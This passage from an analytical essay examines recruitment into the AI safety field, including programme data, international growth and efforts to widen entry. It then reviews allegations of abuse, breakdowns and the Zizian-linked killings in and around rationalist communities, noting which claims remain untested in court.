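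Formal programmes weaken this barrier but do not remove it. MATS asked its alumni in 2025 how the fellowship had helped them. Of the 123 respondents, who were probably among its more successful alumni, 32 mentioned research or technical skill and 30 a stronger résumé, but 24 mentioned professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. An applicant who cannot get to Berkeley or London misses the connections as well as the teaching.

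Without rationalists, AI safety would probably still have gathered around San Francisco and London, and foreigners would still have faced visa requirements and high rents. The field might have depended less on Berkeley and on people vouching for each other. Rationalist writing supplied only a minority of recruits by 2023, so by itself it can only have changed today's mix of nationalities modestly.

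### AI safety research that grew elsewhere

AI safety research has grown rapidly in China without a rationalist readership. The number of AI safety articles with Chinese authors rose by 365 per cent between 2019 and 2024, compared with 66 per cent for those with American authors. Tsinghua University in Beijing produced 588 articles, second in the world to Carnegie Mellon's 646, and ranked first for highly cited articles.

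Chinese researchers are still less prominent in safety than in AI as a whole. Poleg's *U.S. vs. China Share of AI Research Papers* finds that China contributed to roughly twice as many AI papers as the United States in 2025. The United States leads by almost as wide a margin in ETO's count of safety articles. The two sources classify papers differently, so the comparison is rough, but ETO's *The state of global AI research* also found a larger American lead in safety than in language processing.

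Rationalist recruitment is unlikely to be the main cause of that lead. ETO's figures imply about 56,000 safety articles in six years, but *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that only about 600 full-time equivalents did technical work in the field as its author defines it. People outside that field must have written most of the articles, and their work leans American too. Some of the lean arises because ETO includes only articles with English titles and abstracts.

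Chinese experts have also organised themselves differently. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes*, drawing on work by the Carnegie Endowment, describes CnAISDA, a network of existing Chinese institutions that represents the country in discussions abroad and advises its government. It has no staff and almost no budget. Because it is a coalition, officials do not have to choose one institution over the others. Carnegie describes its founders as internationally connected, so foreign ideas about severe AI risk had reached them. But they worked through established institutions and did not require anyone to live communally.

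India's output grew faster still, by 1,481 per cent. Indian articles average 13 citations and American ones 48, partly because many of the Indian articles are recent and have had little time to collect citations. Singapore, with fewer than seven million people, had 165 highly cited articles, compared with India's 100.

Governments have opened other routes into AI safety work. Japan leads a G7 project on AI safety, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, and the United Nations has a scientific panel on AI. More than a hundred experts produced the second International AI Safety Report, which Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the largest global collaboration on the subject. These efforts weaken the claim that serious work on AI safety needed the rationalists' way of finding people, at least once the subject was respectable. The rationalists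 are still relevant to how the field began.

### Programmers, mathematicians and everyone else

In the 2024 LessWrong census, 36.7 per cent of those who gave a profession worked or studied in practical computing, such as programming, 15.4 per cent in AI, 5.6 per cent in other academic computer science and 6 per cent in mathematics. Seven people (2.6 per cent) were in law. Only four (1.5 per cent) were in philosophy, although the forum discusses it a lot. The organiser's list of professions does not include history, sociology or political science. Some respondents may have come from those fields, because the organiser put most answers given by only a few people under "other" (13.1 per cent).

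Recruiting through rationalist communities was more open than academic hiring to people without formal credentials. Only 8.8 per cent of the census's respondents had a doctorate, and more than a quarter had no degree, though some of those were still students. Academic hiring would have rejected some of them outright, including the self-taught Yudkowsky.

The community looked for intelligence rather than credentials. Its census included questions about IQ and exam scores, which is unusual for a survey of a website's readers. Only 66 people gave an IQ, with a mean of 137. This mean is unreliable because people with high scores are more likely to remember and report them. The organiser also asked how much respondents would pay for five extra IQ points, and the median answer was $20,000.

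A community that believes general intelligence matters most can end up with hardly any social scientists, even if it bears them no ill will. On that view, a very clever newcomer should be able to pick up the useful parts of law or economics in a few months, so ten years spent studying how bureaucracies fail look like a modest advantage. Recruiters then look for signs of intelligence that are easy to check, such as Olympiad medals and programming skill, but no contest identifies a promising anthropologist at 17. A lawyer who found LessWrong anyway would have met very few other lawyers there.

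Some of this filtering was reasonable, because much alignment research consists of experiments on AI models and anthropologists usually cannot debug a training run. MATS's 2026 scoring formula for its experimental research track shows how such filtering works. Research skill made up 50 per cent of an applicant's score, technical execution 35 per cent and soft skills 15 per cent. Technical execution was half machine-learning engineering, 30 per cent software engineering and 20 per cent mathematics. MATS then multiplied the research part by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the projects they had applied for, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.6 if it was distant.

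Consider two invented applicants who both get 0.9 for research and 0.8 for soft skills. One is an engineer with directly relevant experience and 0.8 for technical execution. The other is a sociologist with distant experience and 0.2 for technical execution. Their totals are

engineer: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.85

sociologist: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.46.

Nearly half the gap comes from the discount for distant experience, even though the two researchers are equally good. Mathematics counts for only 7 per cent of the score, so the formula reflects what machine-learning teams want more than what LessWrong users admire. MATS has separate tracks for policy and governance, where a sociologist would be a more natural applicant.

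The share of MATS applicants at doctoral level rose from 20 per cent in cohort 6 to 28 per cent in cohort 9. The figure for cohort 10 is 8 per cent, but the education categories for that cohort cover only three-quarters of applicants, so the fall may just reflect how MATS recorded the answers.

The field as a whole has made more room for people who don't write code. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that non-technical work grew from 100 full-time equivalents in 2022, a quarter of the field, to 500 in 2025, almost half. The real rise was probably smaller, because the analysis also puts the long-run growth of non-technical work at about 30 per cent a year, which would have turned 100 into only 220. Growth did speed up around 2023, but a more complete count may explain some of the difference. People in non-technical jobs also weren't necessarily trained in the humanities, since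 a programmer can take a job in policy.

People on the two sides of the field do not always know about each other. The contractor who mapped it for MATS had never heard of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group with 34 employees and a former congressman among its founders, and admitted to disregarding policy altogether. Most of the people the contractor had seen entering AI safety were programmers and others from related fields, people starting their first jobs, and rationalists.

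### Attempts to widen entry

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems) is the most direct attempt to recruit from the missing disciplines. Since 2022 it has run fellowships that pair researchers from fields such as biology, neuroscience and economics with mentors in AI safety. The idea is that people who study evolution, brains or markets already know something about how intelligent systems behave. This suits economists who build models better than historians, so the programme mainly brings in researchers who think in ways similar to those already in the field.

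Impact Academy instead targets experienced professionals. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* describes it as helping capable people leave other careers for AI safety, and lists lawyers and actuaries among the outsiders such groups could recruit. The notes call this "a serious lift" because these recruits start without technical skills or contacts in the field.

Other programmes reach people where they already live. ILINA, based in Nairobi, trains African researchers, and the Condor Initiative has introduced students in Latin America to AI safety. Black in AI Safety & Ethics (BASE) advertised for remote mentors for its autumn 2026 fellowship. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* mentions only one Asian city, Singapore, as a secondary centre. Fellows taught remotely don't need a visa or have to pay rent abroad, but a fellow in Nairobi still has to find a job afterwards, and many of the jobs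 are in California.

There is little evidence on how well these efforts work. Even for technical fellowships in general, there is little information on how many participants go on to build a career in the field. Counting participants by nationality would also miss part of the problem, because someone in Bogotá who takes a course written in Britain, reads the usual forum posts and wins a grant from the usual donors may not bring a different way of thinking.

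Government money could do more, because an academic can apply for it without knowing anyone in Berkeley. In February 2026 the British AI Security Institute's Alignment Project awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The fund had reached £27 million, of which OpenAI supplied £5.6 million. Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost* lists Anthropic and Canadian and Australian public bodies among the other backers. The British government has since promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The institute also has to test new models before release, and will not spend all of that money on outside researchers.

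## What people said happened inside the communities

People who lived and worked among rationalists have described psychological abuse at a research organisation, breakdowns among people close to MIRI and CFAR, and sexual assault. Members of one small group linked to six deaths face murder charges. Outside the criminal cases, most of the evidence is people's own testimony, which no court has tested. Some of the accounts concern groups much more closely involved in AI safety than others. MIRI employed researchers and CFAR trained them, while the group linked to the deaths formed around someone who had broken with both organisations about three years before the first death.

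Brennan gives the fullest account of the smaller groups, based on interviews with ten people who had been in or near them. The interviewees included Brennan's exes and former clients, and the father of Brennan's child's best friend. These ties persuaded people to talk who might have refused a stranger, but they also make it harder for Brennan to be impartial. The ten interviewees were divided among at least three groups, so the account of each group relies on only a few people.

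### A demanding house that went well

SIAI housed early recruits at Benton House, so the house was a direct part of AI safety recruitment. Brennan counts it as a high-demand group (one that asks for extreme commitment and controls much of its members' lives), but says it basically worked.

Mike Blume, the physics student Anna Salamon had talked into coming, told Brennan that he was emerging from a depressed and dysfunctional period when he arrived. On mornings when he was tired, he told himself that the whole reachable future depended on his getting out of bed and learning to program. He now thinks nobody can live like that forever without burning out, but he remembers the time as a big improvement in his mood and his ability to get things done.

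When asked about daily life, people from the groups that turned out well mentioned learning to drive, getting a first programming job, writing posts for LessWrong, helping someone immigrate and scrambling about thirty eggs in a wok. Some people in the early community were harmed. Several interviewees sighed about one man who, they said, had not been in a cult but had inhaled too much nitrous oxide.

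### Leverage Research

In the 2010s Leverage Research, an independent organisation close to the rationalist community, tried to develop a complete theory of the human mind. Its Connection Theory described how a person's goals, beliefs and other mental processes fitted together. Staff drew charts of these connections to solve people's psychological problems. They combined the charts with "belief reporting", in which a person resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. Brennan describes how this could mislead people, since someone briefly irritated with a partner might report not loving them and then leave.

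Leverage's researchers soon noticed that the theory did not explain everything, and they began exploring bodywork and other alternative practices. They came to believe that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions and other subconscious signals. At first they called these processes "demons" as a metaphor, but many of them gradually became convinced that the occult was a real way to manipulate the subconscious. In many research groups, even deciding whose turn it was to buy groceries meant working around somebody's beliefs about magic. Leverage eventually split into factions that fought each other with occult rituals.

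Zoe Curzi, a former member, made the best-known allegations in a long 2021 Medium post, which the journalist Max Read quotes in a 2025 newsletter. Curzi described group sessions of two to six hours in which her faction tried to describe and then remove a demon that had entered their minds from a rival group. She wrote that people there "genuinely thought we were going to take over the US government".

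Brennan's interviewees, speaking about four years later, also described demons, warring factions and very long sessions. Their accounts support Curzi's, but less than if they had spoken first, because her post was famous among rationalists and they had probably read it. They also said that everyone in the worst groups was both a victim and a perpetrator, which is easy to miss in one person's story. A trainer who broke somebody down in a six-hour session, they said, might be losing sleep to panic attacks brought on by a session she had been through herself.

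They insisted that no single person was to blame, which addresses any suggestion of a controlling leader but not Curzi's account of the sessions.

Leverage also varied from one group to the next. Some members wrote about the broad course of human history, others incubated a cryptocurrency called Reserve, and some groups stayed mostly normal to the end. Curzi and a colleague in another group who remembered nothing like what she described could therefore both be right about their own groups.

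Leverage mainly studied psychology and wasn't primarily a route into AI safety, but its staff came from the same social world as many AI safety researchers. Its story shows what could happen to idealistic people in that world, though not how the AI safety field treated the people it hired.

### MIRI and CFAR

Jessica Taylor's allegations concern the field much more directly, since she had worked at MIRI as a researcher. Curzi's essay prompted her to write *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* later in 2021, and she drew the comparison with Leverage herself. In the passages that Read quotes, Taylor wrote that people around MIRI and CFAR had also had psychotic breaks involving talk of demons, and that people in power would "debug" those below them, searching their thoughts for the cause of a problem. She also wrote that she and others had grown distant from old friends and family, who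 did not understand how important the work was supposed to be.

The most prominent reply came from Scott Alexander, in the comments under her post. He did not dispute that people had become psychotic, but he argued that MIRI and CFAR were not the main cause and pointed instead to a circle around Michael Vassar, who had run MIRI and since left. Alexander wrote that Taylor belonged to that circle and that its members tried to "jailbreak" people from ordinary society through hard conversations and, at least sometimes, large amounts of psychedelic drugs. Taylor wrote a second post disputing this.

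Alexander later withdrew his central accusation, that Vassar had made people psychotic. In an update to the comment, he said he had interviewed many of the people involved and had been wrong. Everyone he spoke to had some other risk factor, such as a family history of psychosis or heavy recreational drug use. People who quote the original comment often leave out the update, which is unfair to Vassar.

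Taylor and Alexander both said that several people in and around the two organisations had suffered serious breakdowns. They disagreed about the cause, and neither could settle it. Taylor had lived through the events she described, which made it hard to separate the effects of the workplace from those of the friends, drugs and ideas surrounding it. Alexander is a psychiatrist, but he was reconstructing other people's illnesses from interviews, and he had friends on all sides. His updated explanation is a mixture of drugs, prior vulnerability and frightening ideas, but nobody has published evidence showing how much each contributed.

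Even if Alexander's original explanation had held up, it would not have cleared the community. It would have shifted blame for the harm from an employer to a social circle around it, led by its former head, and a new researcher in Berkeley might have met both in the same week.

Brennan's reporting supports a narrower objection to the comparison with Leverage. CFAR usually tested a new technique on outside volunteers, for about an hour each, and did not hold eight-hour debugging sessions. It dropped techniques that did not seem to leave workshop participants happier and better off. But Brennan also says that CFAR sometimes blurred the line between developing courses, managing staff and giving therapy, which is close to what Taylor meant when she complained about bosses who debugged their juniors. On this evidence, CFAR shared one of Leverage's bad habits, mixing work with therapy, but did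 it far less intensely.

Taylor's account is the one most clearly about AI safety recruitment. But she is one former employee, and she wrote it about four years after she left. It is good evidence of her own experience but weaker evidence of how common that experience was.

### Black Lotus

Black Lotus was a camp at Burning Man, the annual festival in the Nevada desert. Its leader, Brent Dill, built a metaphysical system partly out of *Mage: The Ascension*, a tabletop role-playing game about people who can reshape reality. The system was supposed to help members get past social convention and take charge of their lives. Dill supposedly understood it best, which gave him considerable power over the others.

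Brennan calls Dill an "alleged rapist". The interviewees also spoke of sexual boundary violations and pressure to take drugs. No court appears to have ruled on these allegations. One former member thought Dill's teaching had done more harm than the sex or the drugs. Dill taught that people are selfish and constantly deceive themselves and others, and that men act mostly to get sex and women mostly to get resources for their children. Whenever an outsider seemed popular or admired, Dill would find or invent a way that person was exploiting the weak. The former member took a long time to learn to trust people again.

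Dill also persuaded some people that he was a genius who would achieve extraordinary things once he stopped being depressed. If that were true, almost any amount of money, time or emotional effort spent on him would be worthwhile, and some of his followers acted on that reasoning.

Others got something good out of the camp. One man had spent years in a dead-end job when Dill told him he was clever and could take charge of construction. He ended up running a team of about a dozen for sixteen hours a day, and did it well. Another cherished the experiences the group created when Dill was absent. These memories help explain why people stayed, and they don't contradict the allegations.

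CFAR barred Dill from its events in 2018, after former partners made accusations against him, and later published an account of its mistakes in dealing with him. Black Lotus, which Dill led, did not train anyone in AI safety or hire anyone to work on it. The main link to recruitment is CFAR's admission, because Dill had moved in circles that CFAR brought together.

### The press reports of 2023

Two magazine investigations brought allegations of sexual misconduct to a much wider public. In February 2023, Charlotte Alter reported in TIME that seven women connected to effective altruism described misconduct ranging from harassment and coercion to sexual assault. One said that an influential man, whose role included steering promising students towards sought-after jobs, arranged for her to fly to Britain for a job interview. She said she found that she was expected to stay at his home, where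 he made a sexual remark to her.

Later that month a board member of Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, said publicly that he was the man. He apologised and resigned from the board. The charity hired an outside law firm to investigate his conduct and how its staff had responded. His case is the clearest in either article because he confirmed that the account was about him.

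Ellen Huet's article for Bloomberg, *The Real-Life Consequences of Silicon Valley's AI Obsession*, followed in March and focused more on rationalists and the AI scene around San Francisco. Five women, some anonymous for fear of retribution, told her that men in the community had committed sexual assault or other misconduct against them. Read considers the reporting on sexual misconduct around MIRI, CFAR and the wider scene credible, though he does not endorse every accusation that has circulated.

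Fear of retribution was reasonable in a field where a grantmaker, a landlord and a former boss could all be friends. Anonymity protected the women, but it kept outsiders from checking most of the stories, and men the articles did not name had no public accusation to answer. The seven women and the five can't be counted as twelve cases, because someone may have talked to both reporters. Neither article could show how common such misconduct was.

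TIME's article was mainly about effective altruism, much of which has nothing to do with AI. But the woman who flew to Britain was describing recruitment. A man with influence over careers had invited her to an interview. The Bloomberg allegations arose mostly in a social scene of parties and shared houses, which was hard for a junior researcher to separate from work.

### The Zizians and the break with CFAR

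The most serious cases concern a small, loose group that outsiders call the Zizians, after Ziz, the name used by Jack LaSota. Authorities describe LaSota as the group's apparent leader, according to the Associated Press' *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026). The group's members appear to share radical beliefs about animal rights, gender identity and AI.

LaSota was at first the kind of recruit MIRI and CFAR hoped to attract. She graduated in Alaska in 2013 and moved to the Bay Area in 2016 to look for a job and become more involved in AI safety. She attended workshops and lectures and became well known around both organisations. By 2019, a senior person at CFAR had told her that she would probably do the cause more harm than good. In Read's account, she had also come to believe a former MIRI employee's claim that the institute was hiding sexual abuse.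 Read does not endorse the claim, and nothing on the public record has substantiated it.

On her blog, LaSota was developing a philosophy that eating meat is a holocaust and that each half of the brain is a separate person, who may or may not be good. In November 2019, she and three others put on Guy Fawkes masks and blocked the entrance to a CFAR alumni reunion. In a leaflet, they asked who was deciding the morality that a powerful AI would follow. Police arrested all four, who later sued Sonoma County over their treatment. Rationalists were badly shaken and put up a website warning people about LaSota.

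LaSota then stopped appearing in court, and the group's lawyer told the court she had apparently died in a boating accident. Authorities now allege she faked her death.

### Six deaths in three states

The first of the six deaths came in November 2022 in Vallejo, California. Curtis Lind, a landlord of about 80, was trying to evict several members of the group from land where he let people live in vehicles and containers. A few days before the eviction, attackers badly wounded him with a sword. Lind shot two of them, killing Emma Borhanian.

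On New Year's Eve that year, somebody shot Richard and Rita Zajko in their home in Chester Heights, Pennsylvania. Their daughter Michelle was a friend of LaSota's. CBS News' *Daughter with ties to cultlike group charged in parents' murder in Pennsylvania* reports that police found the couple during a welfare check on 2 January. The medical examiner ruled the deaths homicides.

Lind survived the attack in Vallejo, but someone stabbed him to death on 17 January 2025. Three days later in Vermont, border agents stopped a car carrying Teresa Youngblut, a computer science student, and Felix Bauckholt, a German who had worked for well-known trading firms. Police had been watching the pair for several days after a hotel employee reported that they wore black tactical gear and that Youngblut had a gun. Prosecutors say Youngblut opened fire. Agent David Maland died, and another agent shot Bauckholt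 dead and wounded Youngblut.

Of the six people killed, Lind killed Borhanian while under attack, and a border agent killed Bauckholt. Prosecutors say the other four were murdered, so some reports are wrong to describe six murders. Read also mentions two associates of LaSota's who died by suicide, whom the Associated Press does not count among the six.

### Charges, pleas and verdicts

By February 2026, seven people with ties to the group were in jail in three states, and none had stood trial, according to The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*. Later reports record new charges and more delays, but no verdict in any of the killings. The table lists the most serious charge each of them reportedly faces.

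| Defendant | Charge | Answer | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teresa Youngblut | Murder of David Maland | Plea of not guilty | Sharing of evidence, September 2026 |
| Maximilian Snyder | Murder of Curtis Lind | Plea of not guilty | Awaiting trial, February 2026 |
| Suri Dao | 2022 attack on Lind | Not guilty, according to Dao's lawyer | Paused for competency hearings, February 2026 |
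| Alexander Leatham | 2022 attack on Lind | No comment from Leatham's lawyer | Trial postponed several times by February 2026 |
| Michelle Zajko | Murder of Richard and Rita Zajko | Written denial | Awaiting transfer to Pennsylvania, June 2026 |
| Jack "Ziz" LaSota | Possessing guns as a fugitive | Plea of not guilty | Trial set for March 2027 |
| Daniel Blank | Gun, drug and trespassing offences | Lawyer argues against guilt by association | Case suspended, 2026 |

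Youngblut's case has the highest stakes, because federal prosecutors are seeking the death penalty. Keays (2026), in *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll do it’*, reported from the 28 September hearing, the first in more than a year. Judge Christina Reiss said she would no longer leave the sharing of evidence unsupervised, told the lawyers to agree on a timetable for their motions or have her impose one, and set another hearing for 23 November.

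In handwritten court filings, Michelle Zajko gives a different account of the Vermont shooting. She says that border agents murdered Bauckholt and framed Youngblut, and that police arrested her and her friends to stop them from clearing Youngblut's name. Prosecutors accuse Zajko of supplying the guns, but the federal charge against her in Vermont is the lesser one of lying to a gun dealer.

California prosecutors allege that Snyder killed Lind to stop him testifying about the earlier attack, Sarah Hopkins reported for the news site Open Vallejo in March 2025. Snyder pleaded not guilty that month. Lind was the main witness in the case against Dao and Leatham, so his death may have weakened it, whatever the motive. Snyder's membership of the group is doubtful, because Brennan found that he seemed to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog.

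Pennsylvania prosecutors took three and a half years to charge anybody. On 24 June 2026 they charged Zajko with murder, burglary and conspiracy. The district attorney, Tanner Rouse, said she had not acted alone. He said that if Zajko did not pull the trigger, she was "certainly aligned with those who did" (Ramer, 2026, *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*).

WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder* reports that Rouse admitted to having no "smoking gun". He relied on many smaller pieces of evidence. A neighbour's doorbell camera filmed two people getting out of a car at the house that night, and one of them said "Mom". Investigators matched shell casings from the scene to others in Zajko's garden in Vermont. Law&Crime's *Mom trying to 'bury the hatchet' with daughter gunned down* reports that investigators also say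 she listed mistakes made in the killings, including a failure to leave somebody in Vermont to send misleading text messages from the group's phones.

Zajko denies any part in the deaths and has suggested that her father may have killed her mother and then himself. A jury weighing that suggestion would want to know who the visitors on the recording were. The prosecution has to prove that Zajko was one of them or that she arranged the visit. So far, the public has learned about the prosecution's evidence mostly through a press conference, before any defence lawyer could challenge it in court.

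### What LaSota is charged with

LaSota faces no charge for any of the killings, though news reports often call her the leader of a murderous group. Police arrested her with Zajko and Blank in February 2025, after a landowner in western Maryland found them living in box trucks on his property. Federal prosecutors charged her with having guns and ammunition while a fugitive. She asked the court to dismiss the charge as a violation of her constitutional right to bear arms. In November 2026 she won permission to represent herself (Fenton, 2026, *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution*).

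The most recent details of the case come from Andy Ngo, in *Judge denies trans death cult leader’s release*. Ngo is openly hostile to the group and has written a book about it, so his articles are more useful for dates and rulings than for descriptions of people. LaSota's lawyer had argued that she had already spent about twenty months in custody and that a conviction would probably bring a sentence of 15 to 21 months. On 24 November Judge James Bredar refused to release her, calling her a flight risk and a danger. Her trial should begin in Baltimore on 8 March 2027. LaSota has written to the court that she has done nothing wrong and that evidence in her favour is not getting through.

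Maryland has also suspended its own cases against LaSota and Blank, according to Ngo's *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself*. Blank has been free on bond since February 2026. A state trooper wrote after the arrests that Blank was under investigation over the Zajko deaths. When Rouse announced the charges against Zajko, he said he did not yet know who her co-conspirators were.

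### How close the group was to AI safety

None of the seven defendants appears to have held a job in AI safety. LaSota, who came closest, was a would-be recruit who spent about three years around MIRI and CFAR before turning against them. Bauckholt had taken part in rationalist discussions, and Taylor recognised the name at once when news of the shooting broke. By then, most rationalists thought LaSota's followers were people to avoid.

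Timing matters when assigning responsibility. MIRI and CFAR had no authority over anyone in the group when the first person died in Vallejo, and CFAR had been a target of the group's anger. But LaSota had moved to California because of the ideas about AI that recruiting through rationalist communities was meant to spread, and she met at least some of her associates in those communities. Rationalists warned one another about her after the 2019 protest, but a warning website could do little about someone like Snyder, who seems to have been drawn in by LaSota's blog alone.

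## Were these communities unusually prone to harm, and why?

Some small groups around the rationalist community badly harmed their own members, and a cluster of psychotic episodes in 2017 is hard to explain by chance alone. Nobody knows whether an ordinary rationalist was more likely to be harmed than a similar person elsewhere, because nobody has counted the members or most of the harms. In Brennan's account of the groups that went wrong, which is the most convincing, people with nowhere else to go talked endlessly about one another's minds, believing that the survival of the world might depend on the result.

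### What counts as a cult

People often call a group a cult when they find it strange and dislike it. In the Clearer Thinking podcast episode *Cults and Social Needs* (2021), the host, Spencer Greenberg, guesses that they have five to ten traits in mind, such as unusual beliefs, odd habits and a leader whom members look to for wisdom, and that they use the word once a group has three or four of them. Rationalists would easily meet that threshold, as would many start-ups. Greenberg's guest, Alice Mottola, a student of theology and social work with a long interest in cults, does not think the word fits rationalists.

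The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who had studied political indoctrination in China, gave a stricter definition in his essay *Cult Formation*, and scholars still use it. By this definition, a cult has a charismatic leader who increasingly becomes an object of worship. It uses coercive persuasion, which is sustained pressure that breaks down members' beliefs and replaces them. Its leader and inner circle also exploit the members for money, sex or something else.

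Many sociologists avoid the word "cult" because using it condemns a group before anyone has examined it. "High-demand group" is more neutral, because a group can ask for extreme commitment, as a monastery does, without harming anybody. Benton House was a high-demand group that mostly did its members good.

The table applies Lifton's criteria, taking former members' accounts at face value.

| Group | Worshipped leader | Coercive persuasion | Exploitation by leaders |
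|---|---|---|---|
| Rationalist community as a whole | No, though many defer to Yudkowsky | No | No, though individuals face allegations |
| Benton House | No | No | None reported, though fellows had no wage |
| MIRI and CFAR, around 2017 | Weak signs | Some, by Taylor's account | Little evidence |
| Leverage Research | In places | Yes, in some research groups | Disputed |
| Black Lotus | Yes | Yes | Yes, by members' accounts |
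| Zizians | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The community as a whole does not meet the test, mainly because Yudkowsky has never tried to run it. Brennan describes him as distant from every effort to organise rationalists, surrounded by people who disagree with him, and opposed to members cutting themselves off from others.

MIRI and CFAR are harder to classify. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor recalls Anna Salamon of CFAR objecting that Michael Vassar, MIRI's former head, was causing a colleague to "downvote Eliezer in his head". Taylor took this to mean that the community needed everyone to agree on a leader, which is still far from worship. Salamon said years later that she had worried about bias, because Vassar's influence only ever lowered people's opinions.

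At Leverage, a supervisor told Zoe Curzi that its founder, Geoff Anders, might be the best philosopher who had ever lived. But Brennan's interviewees said the worst behaviour there came from people lower in the organisation, which Lifton's definition doesn't really cover.

Black Lotus is the best example. When a follower objected to something Brent Dill had done, Dill would ask several other people to discuss it with him. If three said he was wrong and the fourth took his side, he sent the fourth to speak to the objector.

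The Zizians, the group linked to six deaths, fit Lifton's criteria less clearly. Brennan points out that they have no former members to interview, and one of the men charged with murder seems to have known the supposed leader mainly from her blog. The criteria describe groups that a leader controls, so they're a poor guide to how dangerous a looser group may become.

### Brennan's explanation

Several of Brennan's interviewees thought the Sequences, which implied that readers could join a small elite, supplied the raw material for a cult. Some readers wanted an authority to remake them and give them a part in saving humanity. Instead they found ordinary people using techniques available in a statistics course and a therapy workbook. A smaller group that claimed to have the real secret could seem much more like what they wanted.

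That promise appealed most to people with serious problems. Brennan found that most members of the dysfunctional groups were in precarious positions, for example because they were mentally ill, unemployed or barely able to pay for a bed in the Bay Area. They were particularly likely to be transgender, and some had lost their families' support. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who has known many members of such groups, told Brennan that people could have opposite experiences of the same organisation. One big difference was whether they felt secure enough to object or leave.

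Precariousness can't be the whole explanation, though, because Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he moved into Benton House, and he flourished there.

Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that the beliefs themselves caused the harm in their groups, whereas academics who study abusive groups often treat beliefs as a cover for what really controls people, such as threats, lack of sleep or a manipulative leader. Rationalists admire "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on everything a belief implies, and "agency", which means pursuing a goal even if it requires breaking rules. A mistaken theory of psychology does little harm if people only argue about it, but people at Leverage used theirs to decide whether they loved their partners.

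Brennan's most extreme example is an obscure version of decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, which the Zizians took to mean that people should always escalate when threatened. They had argued for it seriously for years before anyone died, and Brennan is sure that it caused the violence. No court has tested that claim, and Brennan admits that any account of what went on inside the group is speculative.

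Most people who reach an alarming conclusion check it against what experts or their friends think. Rationalists had learned to distrust experts, and some, finding they could not do better alone, looked for somebody wiser to follow. Brennan sees the same deference among effective altruists, where it usually leads to poorly thought-out opinions about charities. Deference therefore seems to be dangerous only when combined with something else.

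The belief that AI might soon kill everyone could draw people into dysfunctional groups. Somebody who believes it may find it hard to care about being a nurse or a novelist, but many believers lack the skills or the health to work in AI safety. According to Brennan, the lucky ones get repeated rejections or move between small grants, and the unlucky ones join a dysfunctional group that says it can help. To someone who thinks only depression or procrastination keeps them from preventing human extinction, almost any treatment seems worth trying. This is the part of Brennan's account most relevant to AI safety recruitment, because the field persuaded far more people that its work was urgent than it could employ.

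High stakes also distort people's sense of proportion. An interviewee who knew the Zizians said the story about what was at stake made small things seem enormous, while a gunfight with the police might feel no more abnormal than an argument over the dishes.

Lastly, the groups that went wrong talked at length about themselves. One interviewee remembered tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip signalled an intention to let one's comrades down. Brennan argues that five hours of emotional processing can make any conflict seem profound and impossible to solve. Programming, writing papers for outsiders or building a dome in the desert produces results that people can't explain away.

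At Leverage, isolation made this worse. Researchers lived together, dated one another and relied on the organisation for meals, transport and even handling their post. Leverage disliked firing people, so it moved those who were struggling, or hurting others, from one research group to another. The groups also kept their work secret from each other, so the healthier ones couldn't check the rest. Other rationalists added to the isolation by making Leverage's staff defend their employer at parties, until the staff stopped going.

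The best evidence that outside work helped comes from within Leverage. The group incubating the cryptocurrency Reserve did better than the groups devoted to long sessions on each other's psychology, although they all shared a founder and a social world. But nobody assigned staff to these groups at random. Stable people may have preferred practical work, and a group already in trouble may have turned inward as a result.

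Brennan's ten interviews also started from groups that were already known, mostly because they had gone wrong. One interviewee described friends sitting behind blackout curtains with a lot of MDMA, discussing the implications of some idea. Brennan thinks the community keeps producing such groups, and that most of them only waste their members' time. Inward-looking talk may raise the risk of harm considerably even if it only occasionally ends badly. The interviewee did not think the Zizians fitted this pattern at all, but Brennan, who had spoken to others, was inclined to think they did.

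### Abusers, the Bay Area and publicity

A simpler explanation is that a few charismatic people did most of the harm. This fits Black Lotus well, where one former member had wonderful memories of the times when Dill was away, but it fits Leverage badly. Scott Alexander's version, which blamed Vassar for the breakdowns around MIRI and CFAR, did not hold up after Alexander's own later interviews, though readers had found it very persuasive. According to *Occupational Infohazards*, Taylor's follow-up, her original post's LessWrong score fell from above 200 to 61 after Alexander commented, while his comment reached 382. Blaming one person is also comfortable for a community, because it can ban that person without changing anything else.

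Even where there was a villain, we still need to explain why people followed him. Clearer Thinking offers one answer, a theorist's idea that a charismatic figure expresses longings his followers already have but can't put into words. If this is right, Dill and the Sequences are parts of the same explanation.

The Bay Area surely contributed to the harm. Groups there were picking apart each other's psychology long before LessWrong existed, and Taylor wrote that San Francisco's start-up culture regularly produces cult-like structures and the mental health symptoms that go with them. In *Adele Lopez's Shortform* in 2025, Lopez accused the community of being blasé about psychosis. Salamon replied that she thought people in the region who were harmed had mostly been experimenting with drugs or "weird cult things" to be edgy, rather than practising CFAR's techniques as such.

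But Salamon also said that she had campaigned successfully to remove one of CFAR's techniques, which involved a dialogue between conflicting parts of oneself, from its workshops. Several cases had persuaded her that it tended to leave people less healthy, especially if they used it often. So in her judgement, rationalist methods themselves did some of the harm. Comparing rationalists in Berkeley with those in London or Berlin would help to separate the effects of the ideas from those of the place, but no one seems to have done it.

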